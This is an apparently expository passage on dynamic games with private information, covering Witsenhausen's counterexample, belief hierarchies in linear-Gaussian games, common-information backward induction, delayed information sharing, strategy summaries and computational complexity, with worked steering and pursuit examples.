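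provided $k$ is larger than $1-b$. This is linear, and so is agent 2's best reply to it. For $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$, agent 1 pushes the position about 3% farther out. Up to this point the argument is the same as for the team. The difference is that in a zero-sum game one agent's strategy from any equilibrium is also a best reply to the other's strategy from any other equilibrium. Each of the two linear rules has only one best reply, so there is no other equilibrium. A better joint strategy cannot exist either, since any gain for one agent is a loss for the other. Agent 1 has no interest in a code that its opponent can read.

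Linear rules can also become optimal again without conflict, through a change in the cost or in how performance is measured. Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, attribute the failure of linear rules to the product of the two agents' decisions in the cost. In Witsenhausen's problem, this product comes from expanding $(x_0 + u_1 - u_2)^2$. If agent 2 had to estimate the original position $x_0$ instead of $x_1$, the second term would be $(x_0 - u_2)^2$, which has no such product, and a linear rule would be best. Agent 1 would still be signalling, so signalling alone does not make linear rules fail. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, replaced the average cost with an induced norm, which measures the worst-case amplification of the disturbances, and found that linear rules are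 then optimal.

For the original average cost, Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a formula for it. Agent 2's rule is easy to find once agent 1's rule is given. Finding agent 1's rule requires searching over all functions, and the cost has many local minima.

Researchers have therefore looked for bounds and numerical solutions. An earlier result concerns a version in which the position is a long list of numbers. As the list grows without limit, strategies based on quantisation come within a constant factor of the lowest possible cost, whatever $k$ and $\sigma$ are. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) builds on this result and gives a lower bound on the cost for lists of finite length. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang,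 Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) take the conditions under which neither agent can do better by changing its own rule alone, write them as two coupled integral equations, and solve them numerically. Their solutions confirm that linear rules are best for some parameters and nonlinear ones for others. They also prove that the equations have a unique solution in a certain space of functions. In the standard test case, that space cannot contain both the linear pair of rules and the optimal nonlinear pair, because both pairs satisfy the equations.

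Two papers from autumn 2026 continue this work. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* concerns the parameter values at which linear rules stop being best. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* extends the problem beyond two stages.

### Beliefs about shocks instead of beliefs about beliefs

Games with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise can have linear equilibria, as the steering example does, but we still need a way to handle the list of beliefs as it grows over many steps. Babichenko's method starts from the fact that every belief in such a game is ultimately a response to the same random shocks. Similarly, a poker player could track beliefs about the opponents' hands, beliefs about the opponents' beliefs, and so on, or could instead track a single belief about the order of the cards in the deck and how each opponent's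 belief depends on that order.

In the one-step steering example, the shocks are $x$, $v^1$ and $v^2$. After reading $y^1$, driver 1 attributes half of it to $x$, half to the error $v^1$, and nothing to $v^2$. Driver 2's estimate is $(x + v^2)/2$, whatever the shocks turn out to be. Driver 1 puts its own estimates of the shocks into that formula and gets $(y^1/2 + 0)/2 = y^1/4$ as its estimate of driver 2's estimate. Applying the same formulas again gives the next level, without a new variable.

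Babichenko works this out in continuous time for a tug-of-war. (The symbols here follow the notation used so far.) Two agents push the same one-dimensional state, and each has a private sensor:

$$dx_t = (u_t^1 + u_t^2)\,dt + \sigma\,dw_t^0, \qquad dy_t^i = \sqrt{p_i}\,x_t\,dt + dw_t^i.$$

The three noises $w^0$, $w^1$ and $w^2$ are independent, and $p_i$ is the precision of agent $i$'s sensor. Agent 1 wants the state near 1 and agent 2 wants it near −1:

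$$J^1 = E\int_0^T \big((x_t - 1)^2 + r(u_t^1)^2\big)\,dt, \qquad J^2 = E\int_0^T \big((x_t + 1)^2 + r(u_t^2)^2\big)\,dt.$$

Let $w$ stand for all three noises together. Agent $i$'s noise state at time $t$ is its current reconstruction of their whole past,

$$\hat w_t^i(s) = E\big[w_s \mid \text{agent } i\text{'s readings up to } t\big], \qquad 0 \le s \le t.$$

Its rule responds to the reconstructed shocks with fixed weights:

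$$u_t^i = \bar u_t^i + \int_0^t k_t^i(s)\,d\hat w_t^i(s).$$

Here $\bar u_t^i$ is the average action, and $k_t^i(s)$ says how strongly the agent responds at time $t$ to what it now believes about the shock at time $s$. Both are ordinary functions with nothing random in them. Since each reconstruction is itself a weighted sum of the actual shocks, the actions and the state are too. For the state,

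$$x_t = \bar x_t + \int_0^t \xi_t(s)\,dw_s.$$

The impulse response $\xi_t(s)$ is the effect at time $t$ of a unit shock at time $s$. For example, a gust of wind moves the state at once. The agents notice it gradually through their sensors, and their corrections then reduce its effect.

The equilibrium is a set of such functions that reproduces itself. The computation goes round in a loop:

1. Guess the functions $\bar u^i$ and $k^i$ for both agents.
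2. Work out how each shock moves the state under those rules, and how each agent's readings let it reconstruct the shocks.
3. For each agent, hold the other's rule and method of reconstruction fixed and find the best response.
4. Put the best responses in place of the guesses and repeat until nothing changes.

In step 3, a deviation by agent 1 changes agent 2's readings. Agent 2 still interprets them as if agent 1 had followed its equilibrium rule, because the Nash condition keeps agent 2's strategy fixed. No simulation of random paths is necessary. With $T = 1$, $r = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$, precisions of 3 and 10 and a grid of 40 time points, the functions settled to within $10^{-5}$ after 19 rounds.

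### The price of another agent's belief

The best response in step 3 uses prices, like the Lagrange multipliers in the ring game. For agent 1, let $h_t$ be the price of a small change in the state, and $q_t(s)$ the price of a small change in agent 2's belief about the shocks at time $s$. Agent 1's action is then

$$u_t^1 = -\frac1r\,E\big[h_t \mid \text{agent 1's readings up to } t\big],$$

and the prices satisfy two equations that run backward from zero at time $T$:

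$$\frac{dh_t}{dt} = -(x_t - 1) - V_t, \qquad \frac{dq_t(s)}{dt} = -k_t^2(s)^\top h_t + \xi_t(s)^\top V_t.$$

In the second equation, $k^2$ is agent 2's response function. A change in agent 2's belief matters to agent 1 because it changes agent 2's actions, which move the state, which has the price $h$. The term $V_t$ connects the two equations in the other direction. It prices the effect of a change in the state on what agent 2 will believe:

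$$V_t = \sqrt{p_2}\;q_t^{(2)}(t) + p_2\int_0^t \tilde\xi_t(s)\,q_t(s)\,ds.$$

Here $\tilde\xi_t(s)$ is the part of a shock's effect that agent 2 has not yet worked out, and $q_t^{(2)}$ is the marginal value of agent 2's belief about its own sensor noise. If agent 1 pushes the state up, agent 2's reading rises unexpectedly. Agent 2 attributes some of the rise to new sensor noise, which gives the first part of $V_t$, and revises its beliefs about earlier shocks, which gives the integral.

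Babichenko calls $V$ the information wedge. It is zero if agent 1's actions cannot affect agent 2's readings. He describes the rest of the equation for $h$ as the perfect-information part, but in the terms used so far it is the open-loop condition, because it contains no reaction by agent 2. As agent 2's sensor becomes perfect, $V$ turns into the reaction term of the feedback game. The wedge therefore accounts for agent 2's whole reaction, including the part that rests on correct beliefs. In the budget game with noise, $g\,u^*/2$ plays the same role.

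Since $V$ contains $p_2$, a better sensor for agent 2 changes agent 1's average action as well as agent 2's errors, and separation fails here too. (The same model implies that pooling the two sensors' readings would lower both agents' costs.)

Each best-response problem is strictly convex once the opponent's linear rule is fixed, so any set of functions that the loop returns unchanged is a Nash equilibrium against all deviations with finite average effort, including nonlinear ones. Nonlinear equilibria may also exist, and the linear pair in Witsenhausen's problem shows that a linear equilibrium may be far from the best one. Babichenko does not prove that the loop always converges or that a fixed point always exists. The method also assumes that everyone knows the model and that agents' actions reach others only through the state. It replaces an endless list of beliefs with functions of two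 times, which a computer can store on a grid, but it does not shorten what an agent must remember, since the noise state covers every past moment.

### Stopping at the first level

A controller on a vehicle or a spacecraft may have room for only a few numbers. Guan and colleagues limit each agent's memory to one estimate of the state, $z_t^i$, in a two-agent zero-sum game, and let the actions be $u_t^i = K_t^i z_t^i$. To make this possible, they assume that each agent expects the other's estimate to equal its own:

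$$E[z_t^j \mid z_t^i] = z_t^i.$$

The assumption is exact if agent $j$ knows everything that agent $i$ knows, and generally wrong otherwise. In the steering example, driver 1 should expect driver 2's estimate to be half its own. If each driver instead expects the other's estimate to equal its own, both steer by $-y^i/6$ instead of $-y^i/5$. Each driver's average loss is then 0.556 instead of 0.520, and either driver could lower its own loss to 0.549 by switching alone to its best reply.

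Even with this simplification, the estimators and the strategies depend on each other. Guan and colleagues alternate between two passes. The forward pass takes the gains $K$ as given and computes filters that update the estimates as readings arrive. Agent 1 cannot see agent 2's action, so its filter predicts the action as $K_t^2 z_t^1$, using its own estimate in place of agent 2's. The error in agent 1's estimate therefore depends on agent 2's error:

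$$e_{t+1}^1 = \big(A_t + B_t^2K_t^2 - \bar L_t^1C_t^1\big)e_t^1 - B_t^2K_t^2\,e_t^2 + w_t - \bar L_t^1v_t^1,$$

where $e_t^i = x_t - z_t^i$ and $\bar L_t^1$ is the weight on a surprising reading. The backward pass takes the filters as given and applies backward induction to a larger state that consists of $x_t$, $e_t^1$ and $e_t^2$, which gives new gains. The two passes repeat until the gains and the filters stop changing. Guan and colleagues have no proof that this happens, but it did in their experiments. Their forward pass also contains a slip: it treats the disturbance $w_t$ as independent between the two agents' errors, although the same disturbance enters both.

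A pursuer minimises an objective function and an evader maximises it, and both get noisy readings of their relative position. The loss from stopping at the first level of beliefs was measured by comparing that solution with one that allows beliefs of any order.

| Sensors | Cost without an evader's moves | Cost with unlimited beliefs | Cost with first-level beliefs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0.002625 | 0.002895 | 0.002872 | 1% |
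| Pursuer's accurate, evader's almost useless | 0.001092 | 0.001092 | 0.001193 | 9% |
| Evader's accurate, pursuer's almost useless | 3.8583 | 4.0241 | 3.8623 | 4% |

Guan and colleagues report the second gap as 8%, but their costs give 9%. They conclude that the method works well, especially when the sensors are similar. However, the percentage in the last row understates how much the evader loses. With unlimited beliefs, the evader raises the cost by 0.166 above what it would be if the pursuer acted alone. With first-level beliefs, it raises the cost by only 0.004, so it loses almost all its effect on the game. The assumption makes the evader believe that the nearly blind pursuer sees as well as it does, so the evader cannot exploit the pursuer's mistakes. In the second row, the pursuer overestimates a nearly blind evader and prepares for moves that the evader cannot plan.

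The gaps also measure the difference in cost between two solutions, not how much an agent could gain by deviating from one of them. That gain should be small in an approximate equilibrium, but two solutions can have similar costs even when it is large.

### Adding one level at a time

*Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) further develops a method that produces the solution with unlimited beliefs. Agent 2 begins by doing nothing, so agent 1 faces an ordinary one-agent LQG problem, whose solution keeps one estimate of the state. With that solution fixed, agent 2 faces another ordinary LQG problem, in which the unknowns are the state and agent 1's estimate of it. Agent 1 then responds to agent 2's new rule, and so on.

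Every step uses standard methods, but each agent has to store more numbers every round. If the state has $n$ components, agent 1 keeps $(2m-1)n$ numbers in round $m$ and agent 2 keeps $2mn$. In the paper's main example, one spacecraft chases another in low orbit and the state has six components, so by the third round the pursuer keeps 30 numbers and the evader keeps 36.

In the steering example, if driver 2 does nothing, driver 1 steers by $-0.25\,y^1$. Driver 2's best reply is $-0.1875\,y^2$, driver 1's reply to that is $-0.2031\,y^1$, and the next is $-0.1992\,y^2$. The distance between the coefficient's size and its equilibrium value of 0.2 shrinks fourfold each round. This comes from two halvings, because each driver offsets only half of the steering it expects from the other and expects the other's reading to be only half its own.

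The numerical results in *Best Response Dynamics* follow the same pattern, with the value of the game settling after a few rounds. The paper attributes this to agents' limited ability to observe or influence higher-order beliefs, which means that adding those beliefs to the problem changes little. If the process converges, neither agent can gain by deviating within the class of linear strategies with this kind of memory. But convergence has been observed only in experiments, not proved in general, and the method requires every intermediate problem to have a solution. There could be no solution if, for example, the evader is penalized too little for moving and can increase the objective without limit.

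The spacecraft example adds a more direct form of deception. Each craft can jam the other's sensor, so agent 1's reading becomes

$$y_t^1 = C^1x_t + D^2u_t^2 + v_t^1,$$

where $D^2$ describes how strongly agent 2's jamming affects it. A lone agent could subtract the effect of its own signals on its sensor, but agent 1 does not know $u_t^2$ and has to estimate the jamming together with the state. Everyone still knows how effective the jamming is. An agent unsure of that would need a separate hierarchy of beliefs for each possibility, which the paper leaves to future work.

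### Reading beliefs from actions

So far, agents have had to infer each other's actions from the state, but in bargaining they see each other's offers directly. Hambly and colleagues consider two parties negotiating over something whose value changes, such as a country and a mining company discussing extraction rights. Each party has a private, noisy reading of the value and sees all of the other's past actions.

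If agent 2 uses the rule $u^2 = F^2\hat x^2$, where $\hat x^2$ is its estimate, then its action contains information about that estimate. Agent 1 first uses the action to correct its estimate of the previous state:

$$(\hat x_{t-1}^1)^+ = \hat x_{t-1}^1 + G_{t-1}\big(u_{t-1}^2 - F_{t-1}^2\hat x_{t-1}^1\big).$$

The matrix $G$ sets the size of the correction. Agent 1 then predicts the next state from the corrected estimate and updates that prediction with its own new reading. If agent 2's action has at least as many components as the state, agent 1 can usually recover $\hat x^2$ exactly, and both agents then have the same corrected estimate. If the action has fewer components, agent 1 recovers only some combinations of the components of $\hat x^2$.

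Hambly and colleagues conclude that the chain of beliefs stops at the second step, with agent 1 expecting agent 2's estimate to equal its own. They in effect derive the assumption that Guan and colleagues make. The derivation is sound at the start of the game, when Hambly and colleagues treat the two estimates as independent readings of the state with no shared prior knowledge. It fails later because the agents then start each step from shared information, and both estimates lean towards it.

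The steering example shows the size of the error. Both drivers know in advance that $x$ is around 0, and their estimates are $y^1/2$ and $y^2/2$. If driver 1 learns driver 2's estimate, the correction formula averages the two, which gives $(y^1+y^2)/4$. This counts the shared prior knowledge twice. The correct combination is $(y^1+y^2)/3$, which lowers the average squared error from 0.375 to 0.333.

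The correction also requires agent 2 to use the gain $F^2$ that agent 1 expects. If agent 2 shades its offers, agent 1 recovers the wrong estimate, and agent 2 may profit from that. Hambly and colleagues also assume that the rules are linear and that each agent's sensor responds to every component of the state.

When actions do reveal the estimates exactly, the agents can correct the double counting without restarting the regress. Both would combine their estimates with the correct weights and begin the next step from the same shared estimate. Agent 1 would then expect agent 2's next estimate to lie between the shared estimate and agent 1's own new estimate, at a point that both can compute from the quality of agent 2's sensor.

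## When does backward induction over time still work?

Backward induction works only if, at each step, all agents share a description of the situation that contains everything about the past that still matters. In a feedback game, the current state is enough.

With private information, there may be no description of the current state that every agent knows. If two drivers have separate sensors, neither can evaluate a value function that depends on both drivers' readings. Each could instead act on a belief about the other's readings, but that belief may depend on the rules both drivers used at earlier steps, which backward induction has not yet computed.

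### A coordinator for each agent

Nayyar, Gupta, Langbort and Başar identified a class of games without this circularity in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*. For two agents, their common-information approach has five steps:

1. Split what agent $i$ knows at time $t$ into the common information $C_t$ and the agent's private information $P_t^i$.
2. Imagine a coordinator for each agent who sees only $C_t$. The coordinator cannot choose the action, because the best action depends on $P_t^i$. It chooses a prescription $\gamma_t^i$ instead, which is a rule that gives an action for every value $P_t^i$ might have.
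3. Compute the common belief $\pi_t$, the joint probability distribution of the state and both agents' private information given $C_t$ alone.
4. For every common belief that could arise at the last step, solve a one-step game. Chance draws the state and the private information from $\pi_T$, each agent sees its own part, and both act once. Record the equilibrium costs as $V_T^i(\pi_T)$.
5. Go back one step and do the same, with the later costs included.

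At step $t$, agent $i$'s cost in the one-step game is

$$c^i(x_t, u_t^1, u_t^2) + V_{t+1}^i\big(F_t(\pi_t, z_{t+1})\big),$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is whatever becomes common information next and $F_t$ is the Bayesian update of the common belief.

The coordinators know less than the agents, but this doesn't restrict the strategies available. An ordinary strategy is a table that gives an action for every combination of common and private information. The coordinator picks the row for the common information, and the agent finds the entry in that row for its private information. So the equilibria of the coordinators' game correspond one to one with those of the original game. Unlike the agents, the coordinators all know the same things, and they can base their choices on the common belief, as players in a feedback game base theirs on the state.

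Backward induction over time requires two assumptions in these games. The first is that common information never shrinks, and that anything added to it at the next step comes from the agents' current private information, their latest actions and their new observations. It also requires that each agent's private information change only through its own actions and observations.

The second assumption is that the common belief does not depend on past strategies. Any two sets of strategies that could have produced the same shared record must lead to the same $\pi_t$. Otherwise, the action that agent 1 would have taken after a reading it did not get affects what everybody concludes from the action it did take. The agents then cannot find the best action for each private reading separately, because the whole prescription influences the next common belief.

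When both assumptions hold and the game is finite, the procedure always finds an equilibrium, provided the agents may randomise.

### A two-step example

In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 sees it, and agent 2 gets a reading that is wrong a third of the time. Each picks 0 or 1. Agent 2 pays 1 whenever their actions differ. Agent 1 pays 1 if both pick 0 in state 0, and also if agent 2 picks 1 in state 1. The next state is 1 with probability

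- 3/4 if the actions match in state 0;
- 1/2 if they match in state 1;
- 3/5 if they differ.

The agents then exchange their observations and actions and play once more.

At the second step, both agents picking 1 whatever they see is an equilibrium. Agent 2 has no loss because the actions match. Agent 1 has a loss of 1 in state 1, which it cannot prevent because agent 2's action alone causes it. The value functions are therefore the probability of state 1 for agent 1 and zero for agent 2.

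At the first step, each agent picks the opposite of what it sees. For agent 1, the alternatives look like this:

| State that agent 1 sees | Its action | Expected cost now | Probability that the next state is 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.900 |

In state 1, agent 1's action does not change its current cost, but matching agent 2's action makes state 1 less likely next time. Agent 2 probably reads 1 and picks 0, so agent 1 picks 0 too. Averaged over the two states, agent 1's cost is 47/60, or about 0.783, and agent 2's is 1/3.

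The common belief at the second step depends only on the previous state and on whether the actions matched. It has only three possible values, because a mismatch leads to the same belief in either state. Each step after the first requires solving only three small games, however long the whole game is.

### One step late and two steps late

The second assumption holds when agents share information one step late, but generally not when they share it two steps late. Suppose a gust leaves a car one metre to the left or right of the lane's centre with equal probability, so $x_1$ is −1 or 1. Driver 1 sees the offset and steers by $u_1$, which moves the car to $x_2 = x_1 + u_1$. If the offset is 1 and driver 1 steers by −1, the common belief about $x_2$ is as follows.

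| Driver 1's rule | Drivers share everything one step late | Drivers share everything two steps late | Actions are public, but observations arrive two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the offset, $u_1 = -x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always steer by −1 | 0 | 0 or −2, equally likely | 0 or −2, equally likely |

With a delay of one step, everybody at time 2 knows both $x_1$ and $u_1$ and can add them up. They do not need driver 1's rule, which would only help them guess a hidden number. With a delay of two steps, $x_1$ is still hidden at time 2, and what the others believe depends on how they think driver 1 responded to it. This is true even if the action is public, because what "steered by −1" reveals about $x_1$ depends on the rule.

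The dependence is harmful because agents can deviate in secret. Suppose the rule is to correct the offset, but driver 1 always steers by −1. The others still believe the car is at 0. To plan the next step, driver 1's coordinator needs both the correct belief, that the car is at 0 or −2, and the others' mistaken belief, which determines what they will do. As Nayyar and colleagues point out, a coordinator's best reply may then depend on two beliefs, so it is no longer safe to search only strategies that use just the common belief.

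Backward induction still works in some games with longer delays. If no agent's actions affect the state, agents can share their observations any number of steps late. If only agent 1's actions affect the state, agent 2 can share its observations any number of steps late, provided agent 1's observations and actions reach agent 2 at most one step late. Agent 2's unshared observations influence its actions, but those actions don't affect the state, so nobody has to infer their effect on it.

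### A ring with a slow radio link

This approach does not help with a ring on its own. No vehicle's position is visible to all three drivers, so the common information never grows beyond what everyone knew at the start, and the common belief about later positions depends entirely on the drivers' strategies.

A radio link that broadcasts every position and action one step late changes this. Take the last step of the three-vehicle game with all weights equal to 1 and desired gaps of zero, and let an independent gust $w^i$ displace each vehicle just before it. From the broadcast, all drivers compute the same predicted positions. Driver 1 also sees $w^1$ and $w^2$, but not $w^3$. The condition for driver 1's best action is, as before,

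$$4u^1 = g - 3x^1 + \text{expected final positions of vehicles 2 and 3}.$$

Suppose each driver adds $\alpha$ times the gust on its own vehicle and $\beta$ times the gust on the vehicle it watches to the action it would take without gusts. Driver 1 then expects driver 2 to add $\alpha w^2$ and driver 3, who watches vehicle 1, to add $\beta w^1$. Matching the terms in $w^1$ and $w^2$ gives

$$4\alpha = -3 + \beta, \qquad 4\beta = 1 + \alpha,$$

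so $\alpha = -11/15$ and $\beta = 1/15$. If vehicle 2 is a metre ahead of its predicted position, driver 1 goes about 7 centimetres farther.

With the broadcast, everyone knows the previous positions and actions, so only a gust on vehicle 2 can explain the surprise. Without it, the answer depended on whether driver 1 blamed driver 2 or vehicle 3. With the broadcast, the one-step game has a single equilibrium, and backward induction can continue from there with the three predicted positions as its state.

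### Linear dynamics and Gaussian noise

In general the common belief is a whole probability distribution, which is an awkward input to a value function. Gupta and colleagues, in their 2014 paper on linear-Gaussian games, show that under the same two assumptions, the common belief is Gaussian when the dynamics and observations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Its covariance matrix depends on neither the data nor the strategies, so the agents can compute it in advance. Only the mean depends on what happens, so the value function can take the mean, a short list of numbers, in place of the whole distribution.

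Let the two drivers from the steering example share a car for two steps. The initial offset $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, every reading has an independent error of variance 1, and a gust $w$ of variance 2/3 strikes between the steps:

$$x_2 = x_1 + u_1^1 + u_1^2 + w, \qquad x_3 = x_2 + u_2^1 + u_2^2.$$

Driver $i$ pays $(u_1^i)^2 + (u_2^i)^2 + x_3^2$, and the drivers share readings and actions one step late. At the second step, the common belief about $x_2$ has some mean $m$ and a variance of 1, of which 1/3 remains from the uncertainty about $x_1$ and 2/3 comes from the gust. The equilibrium rules are

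$$u_2^i = -\frac{m}{3} - \frac{y_2^i - m}{5}.$$

Each driver corrects a third of the offset that both expect, plus a fifth of the difference between its own reading and the expected reading. The cost from then on is $2m^2/9$ plus a constant.

At the first step, the drivers know that the next common mean will be

$$m = \frac{y_1^1 + y_1^2}{3} + u_1^1 + u_1^2.$$

Each driver minimises its expected value of $(u_1^i)^2 + 2m^2/9$, and the solution is $u_1^i = -y_1^i/12$. If sharing took two steps, we could not have written the term $2m^2/9$ before finding the first-step rules, because driver 1's second reading would depend on an action by driver 2 that driver 1 had not yet heard about.

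For quadratic costs, Gupta and colleagues give conditions under which each one-step game between the two agents has exactly one equilibrium, even if the agents may use nonlinear rules. Backward induction then has only one solution, which the agents can find by solving linear equations.

A simple sufficient condition of this type applies when each action is a single number. Suppose agent 1's best action changes by $a$ for each unit change in the action it expects from agent 2, and agent 2's best action changes by $b$ for each unit change in the action it expects from agent 1. If $|ab| < 1$, repeatedly substituting one best reply into the other shrinks any difference between two candidate solutions to zero, because taking an expectation never increases its mean square. In the two-step steering game, $a$ and $b$ are both −1/2 at the second step and −2/11 at the first, so the condition holds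 easily.

### Witsenhausen's conjecture

Control theorists had already found the difference between one-step and longer delays in teams. In 1971 Witsenhausen proposed that a team with delayed sharing performs just as well if each member replaces the shared record with a belief about the state at the time the record ends. In 1978 Varaiya and Walrand proved this for a delay of one step and gave a counterexample for longer delays.

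The belief leaves out the rules members followed during the last few steps. With a longer delay, members need those rules to interpret recent actions, and the rules may have depended on older shared data that the belief does not preserve.

The remedy is to remember the recent prescriptions, or just the parts that still matter. Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021) identify those parts in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*. With a delay of two steps, a prescription is a table with a row for each possible older private state and a column for each newer one. One step later the team has learned the older state, so it can keep that state's row and discard the others. With a delay of $d$ steps, it keeps the relevant parts of the last $d-1$ prescriptions.

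A team does not need the second assumption. Nayyar and colleagues first let the coordinators observe each other's past prescriptions, which makes backward induction possible. They then remove this extra information, which changes nothing because each coordinator can compute what the other must have prescribed. This last step fails in a game. A coordinator that observes a deviation reacts to it, but one that only computes the expected prescription never finds out. The two versions have the same costs on the equilibrium path but not after a deviation, so an equilibrium when prescriptions are observed need not be an equilibrium when they are hidden.

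### Finding rules and beliefs together

If beliefs do depend on strategies, one can still move backward in time but has to solve for the beliefs along the way. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis proposed this in 2016 for games among individuals, and Tang and colleagues extended it to competing teams. For each common belief at time $t$, they look for a set of rules and a formula for updating beliefs that satisfy two conditions:

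- the rules are an equilibrium of the one-step game in which everybody updates beliefs by this formula;
- the formula is what Bayes' rule gives if everybody follows these rules.

Each step of the recursion is now a fixed-point problem, because the rules and the formula depend on each other. If every step has a solution, the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

This scheme still works after a secret deviation because, in this model, all actions are public and, given those actions, each team's state evolves independently of the others'. If agent 1 is a team of one and deviates, the common belief about its state becomes wrong, but agent 1 knows its own state. The common belief about everyone else's state remains correct, so agent 1 can keep using the same belief as the others.

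Ouyang and co-authors conjectured that equilibria of this kind always exist. Tang and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a three-step game. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gives a two-step version.

### A game with no belief-based equilibrium

The state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and only agent 1 sees it. Agent 1 can keep the state or flip its sign, and receives 0.1 from agent 2 for keeping it. Agent 2 sees whether agent 1 kept or flipped the state, but not the state itself, and then picks "up" or "down". If the final state is 1 and agent 2 picks up, it pays agent 1 a further 2. If the final state is −1 and agent 2 picks down, it pays a further 1. Otherwise it pays nothing more.

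Agent 2 is indifferent between up and down if it believes that the final state is 1 with probability 1/3, since either choice then has an expected cost of 2/3. In equilibrium, agent 1 makes the final state 1 with probability 1/3 from either starting state. Agent 2's belief is therefore 1/3 whether it sees "kept" or "flipped".

For agent 1 to randomise, it must be indifferent as well. Write $b_F$ for the probability that agent 2 picks up after a flip and $b_K$ for the probability that it does so after a keep. Starting from −1, flipping and keeping must be equally good for agent 1, and likewise starting from 1:

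$$2b_F = 0.1 + (1 - b_K), \qquad 1 - b_F = 0.1 + 2b_K.$$

The solution is $b_F = 0.433$ and $b_K = 0.233$, so agent 2 has to pick up more often after a flip. A strategy that uses only agent 2's belief cannot do this, because the belief is the same in both cases.

If agent 2 chose up a third of the time in both cases, agent 1 would always keep the state, because keeping it would earn 0.767 from either start, while flipping it would earn only 0.667. Both final states would then be equally likely, and agent 2 would prefer to always choose down.

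The belief-based approach fails in every equilibrium of this game, because agent 1 has only one equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, agent 1's equilibrium strategies are those that maximise the payoff it can guarantee. That payoff is piecewise linear in agent 1's two probabilities, so we only need to compare its values at the corners of the pieces. It is 0.717 at (1/3, 1/3) and at most 0.6 at the other corners. The same argument works if the reward for keeping is any number $c$ between 0 and 1/3, with $b_F = 1/3 + c$ and $b_K = 1/3 - c$.

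Agent 2 can forget whether agent 1 kept or flipped the state and still reply equally well, since up and down are equally good replies in both cases. But in equilibrium, agent 2 must choose between them in the proportions that keep agent 1 indifferent, and those proportions depend on information that no longer affects agent 2's own payoff.

Tang and colleagues identify two kinds of game in which belief-based equilibria exist. In the first, team members share their states with each other one step late. In a graph of the game, an arrow runs from one team to another if the first team's state or action directly affects the second team's dynamics, observations or payoff. An equilibrium exists if public information lets everyone work out the state of every team that lies on a loop of arrows. Any private information that a team reveals then goes to teams that cannot affect that team in return. Vehicles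 that all try to keep a set distance from one another form loops, so the theorem covers them only if their positions become public.

In the second class of games, nobody can influence the states or the public observations, and no team's payoff depends directly on its own state. The teams can then all ignore their private information.

Tang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if each coordinator keeps the whole shared history and compresses only the private information, reducing it to the last state its team has shared and the relevant parts of recent prescriptions. The drawback is that the shared history keeps growing.

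### How much an agent can safely forget

The 2024 paper by Tang and colleagues treats the question more generally for finite games. Suppose each agent reduces its information to a summary $K_t^i$ that it can update at each step without revisiting earlier information. The summary must not depend on the agents' strategies. One might want two different things from such a summary.

Summaries are mutually sufficient if each agent loses nothing by relying on its own summary when all the others rely on theirs. Given the others' summary-based strategies, an agent's summary $K_t^i$ and its action must predict its payoff and next summary as well as its full information and action would. At least one equilibrium in summary-based strategies then exists, and no agent can gain by deviating from it, even if it remembers everything it has observed. Under the assumptions of Nayyar and colleagues, the common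 belief combined with private information is mutually sufficient.

Mutually sufficient summaries may still eliminate equilibria. In an example from the 2024 paper, agent 1 picks 0 or 1, gains that amount, and agent 2 loses it. Agent 2 sees the choice and then adds either 1 or −1 to agent 1's payoff, without changing its own. If agent 2 forgets the choice, its response cannot depend on it, so agent 1 always picks 1 and agent 2 ends up with −1. If agent 2 remembers, it can add 1 after a 0 and −1 after a 1. Agent 1 then picks 0, because its total payoff is 1 instead of 0, and agent 2 loses nothing. Remembering the choice lets agent 2 reward and punish, even though it does not help agent 2 predict the rest of the game.

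A summary is unilaterally sufficient if it is good enough whatever the others do, including when they use everything they know. It must satisfy two conditions:

- given the summary, the rest of the agent's information reveals nothing more about the others' strategies;
- the summary predicts the state and the others' full information as well as the agent's full information does.

If every agent's summary passes this test, summary-based equilibria produce the same set of payoffs as all equilibria. An agent could use information outside its summary only to randomise privately, which it can do without that information. For example, if all actions are public and each agent's state moves independently given those actions, an agent can ignore its own past states and use only its current state and the public history.

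Tang and colleagues prove this for Nash equilibria and for sequential equilibria. The result fails for weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a looser concept that allows any belief after a surprise. An agent that remembers an irrelevant coin toss may then attribute the surprise to one cause after heads and another after tails, and so justify a mixture of threats that no single belief would support.

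Belief-based summaries like those in the keep-or-flip game are harder to analyse because they depend on strategies. Finding strategy-dependent summaries that guarantee an equilibrium was still an open problem in 2024.

### What the computation costs

Even when backward induction works, the number of cases can be enormous. In the two-step example with three common beliefs, the shared record grows by four binary numbers per step. If the game continued to a fifth step, there would be 65,536 possible records. A rule for that step must cover every record paired with each of the two possible private observations, so each agent would have $2^{131{,}072}$ rules to choose from. Using the common belief reduces the problem at that step to three small games. Without such structure, the number of one-step games can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Solving them still takes far less work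 than searching through all strategies, whose number grows as an exponential of an exponential.

No method avoids the difficulty in general. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein showed in 2002 that deciding whether some pair of strategies reaches a given expected payoff is NEXP-complete for a team of two agents with different observations and a limited number of steps. NEXP consists of the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the hardest of them provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The corresponding problem for a single agent with partial observations is PSPACE-complete, so it is no harder and probably easier.

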